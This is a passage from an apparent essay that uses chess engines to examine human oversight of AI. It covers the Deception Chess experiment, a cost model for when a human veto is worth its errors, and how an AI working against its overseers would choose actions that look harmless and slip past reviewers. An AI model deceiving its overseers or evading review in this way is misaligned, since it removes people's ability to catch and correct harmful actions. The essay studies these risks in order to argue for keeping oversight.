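Tournament rules also protect human skill. Players may not use engines during a game, so they have to maintain their own judgement, and grandmasters use that judgement when they check an engine's lines at home. Few other professions forbid their members to use AI when their performance matters most. He and colleagues cite research in which steady reliance on AI eroded programmers' ability to debug and check code. An overseer who relies on AI in this way becomes weaker while the machine becomes stronger, and chess has no real precedent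 for this.

The games look most reassuring about whether people will still care what other people do. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, points out that more people play and watch chess than ever, although a phone can now beat a grandmaster. He concludes that performance is not what gives an activity its meaning, and that people will go on valuing what others do. This is convincing for music, novels and chess, which spectators watch for the sake of the players. It has little bearing on oversight, because people want database code or a medical diagnosis to be right, whoever produces it.

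### Competence and aims

Stafford also says that AI does not value or intend anything. This is a fair description of Stockfish, which has no goal outside the game. Someone who always plays its first choice risks only boredom. Players can therefore decide whether to trust an engine based on its competence alone. With other AI systems, an overseer also has to ask what the system is working towards.

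Arbital defines an instrumentally efficient agent as one that finds the best available way to achieve its own goals, which may differ from yours. If you share its goals and it makes a surprising choice, it has probably seen something you missed, so evidence of its competence counts against most vetoes. If you don't share its goals, it has probably found an excellent way to get something you don't want, and the same evidence makes a veto more urgent.

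Mild versions of this occur even in chess. A player who wants to set problems for a tired opponent, or who has entered the correspondence trial that scores some draws higher than others, has a different goal from the one the engine was built to maximise. Players can recognise this difference if they know what the engine maximises, even if they don't understand chess better than it does.

An engine's aims are easy to know because its programmers wrote the objective down. It is much harder to know the aims of a system whose training rewarded it for pleasing people across thousands of tasks. In Deception Chess, the one experiment here in which the advisers' aims were in doubt, a player talked to his advisers for two and a half hours and still mistook a liar for the honest one.

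### When a mistaken veto is worth its price

Even if the preview argument is right and nearly every veto is a mistake, people shouldn't necessarily give up the veto. In chess, only the average result matters and the worst possible move loses one game, but in other settings a single bad decision can do more damage than thousands of good ones can repair.

Let q be the chance that an action proposed by a machine would do serious harm, L the cost of that harm, and d the share of such actions that the overseer stops. Let f be the share of sound actions that the overseer wrongly blocks and c the cost of each. When harmful actions are rare, the veto pays for itself if

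qdL > fc.

In an invented example, one action in 100,000 does $10 million of damage. The overseer stops only a fifth of these actions and also blocks 2% of sound ones, at a cost of $500 each. On average, the overseer prevents $20 of damage per action and causes $10 of losses through mistaken vetoes. In a million actions, the overseer prevents two disasters out of ten and makes about 20,000 mistaken vetoes, or 10,000 for every useful one. Removing the overseer would raise accuracy from 98% to 99.999%, so anyone who counted only correct decisions would do it. Over those million actions, they would lose about $10 million, minus whatever the overseer's time costs.

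The least certain input to this argument is d. An overseer who has seen 10,000 of their objections prove groundless will probably object less, and at some point the remaining vetoes no longer justify the time spent reviewing. If the overseer approves everything, the veto prevents nothing. Silent approvals, like those that doubled at the company in He's study, don't show whether the reviewer looked. An employer could find out by occasionally slipping known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewers catch.

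That would measure how well people catch accidents. It would be less informative about a system working against its overseers, because such a system would choose actions that looked harmless to them. Aphyer gave mostly good advice for this reason. The Go research supports the same conclusion, because ordinary games hardly ever exposed the weakness that the attacking program exploited. An overseer's record against honest mistakes therefore gives at best an upper limit for d against deliberate ones.

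A person who can't judge a machine's individual choices can still limit what it is able to do, for instance by withholding money, passwords or the power to act without a delay. The chess equivalent is a handicap. The post that presented AlphaZero as reassuring estimates that each missing pawn lowers an engine's rating by about 200 points. Without its queen, AlphaZero would drop from about 3500 to 1500 and reliably lose to a grandmaster. Any player will lose with a large enough handicap, but the estimate no longer fits the results. By the same rule, an engine with a knight in place of its queen is six pawns down and should play at about 2300. A grandmaster rated 2500 should score 76% against it, but several grandmasters failed Larry Kaufman's challenge at blitz with exactly that handicap.
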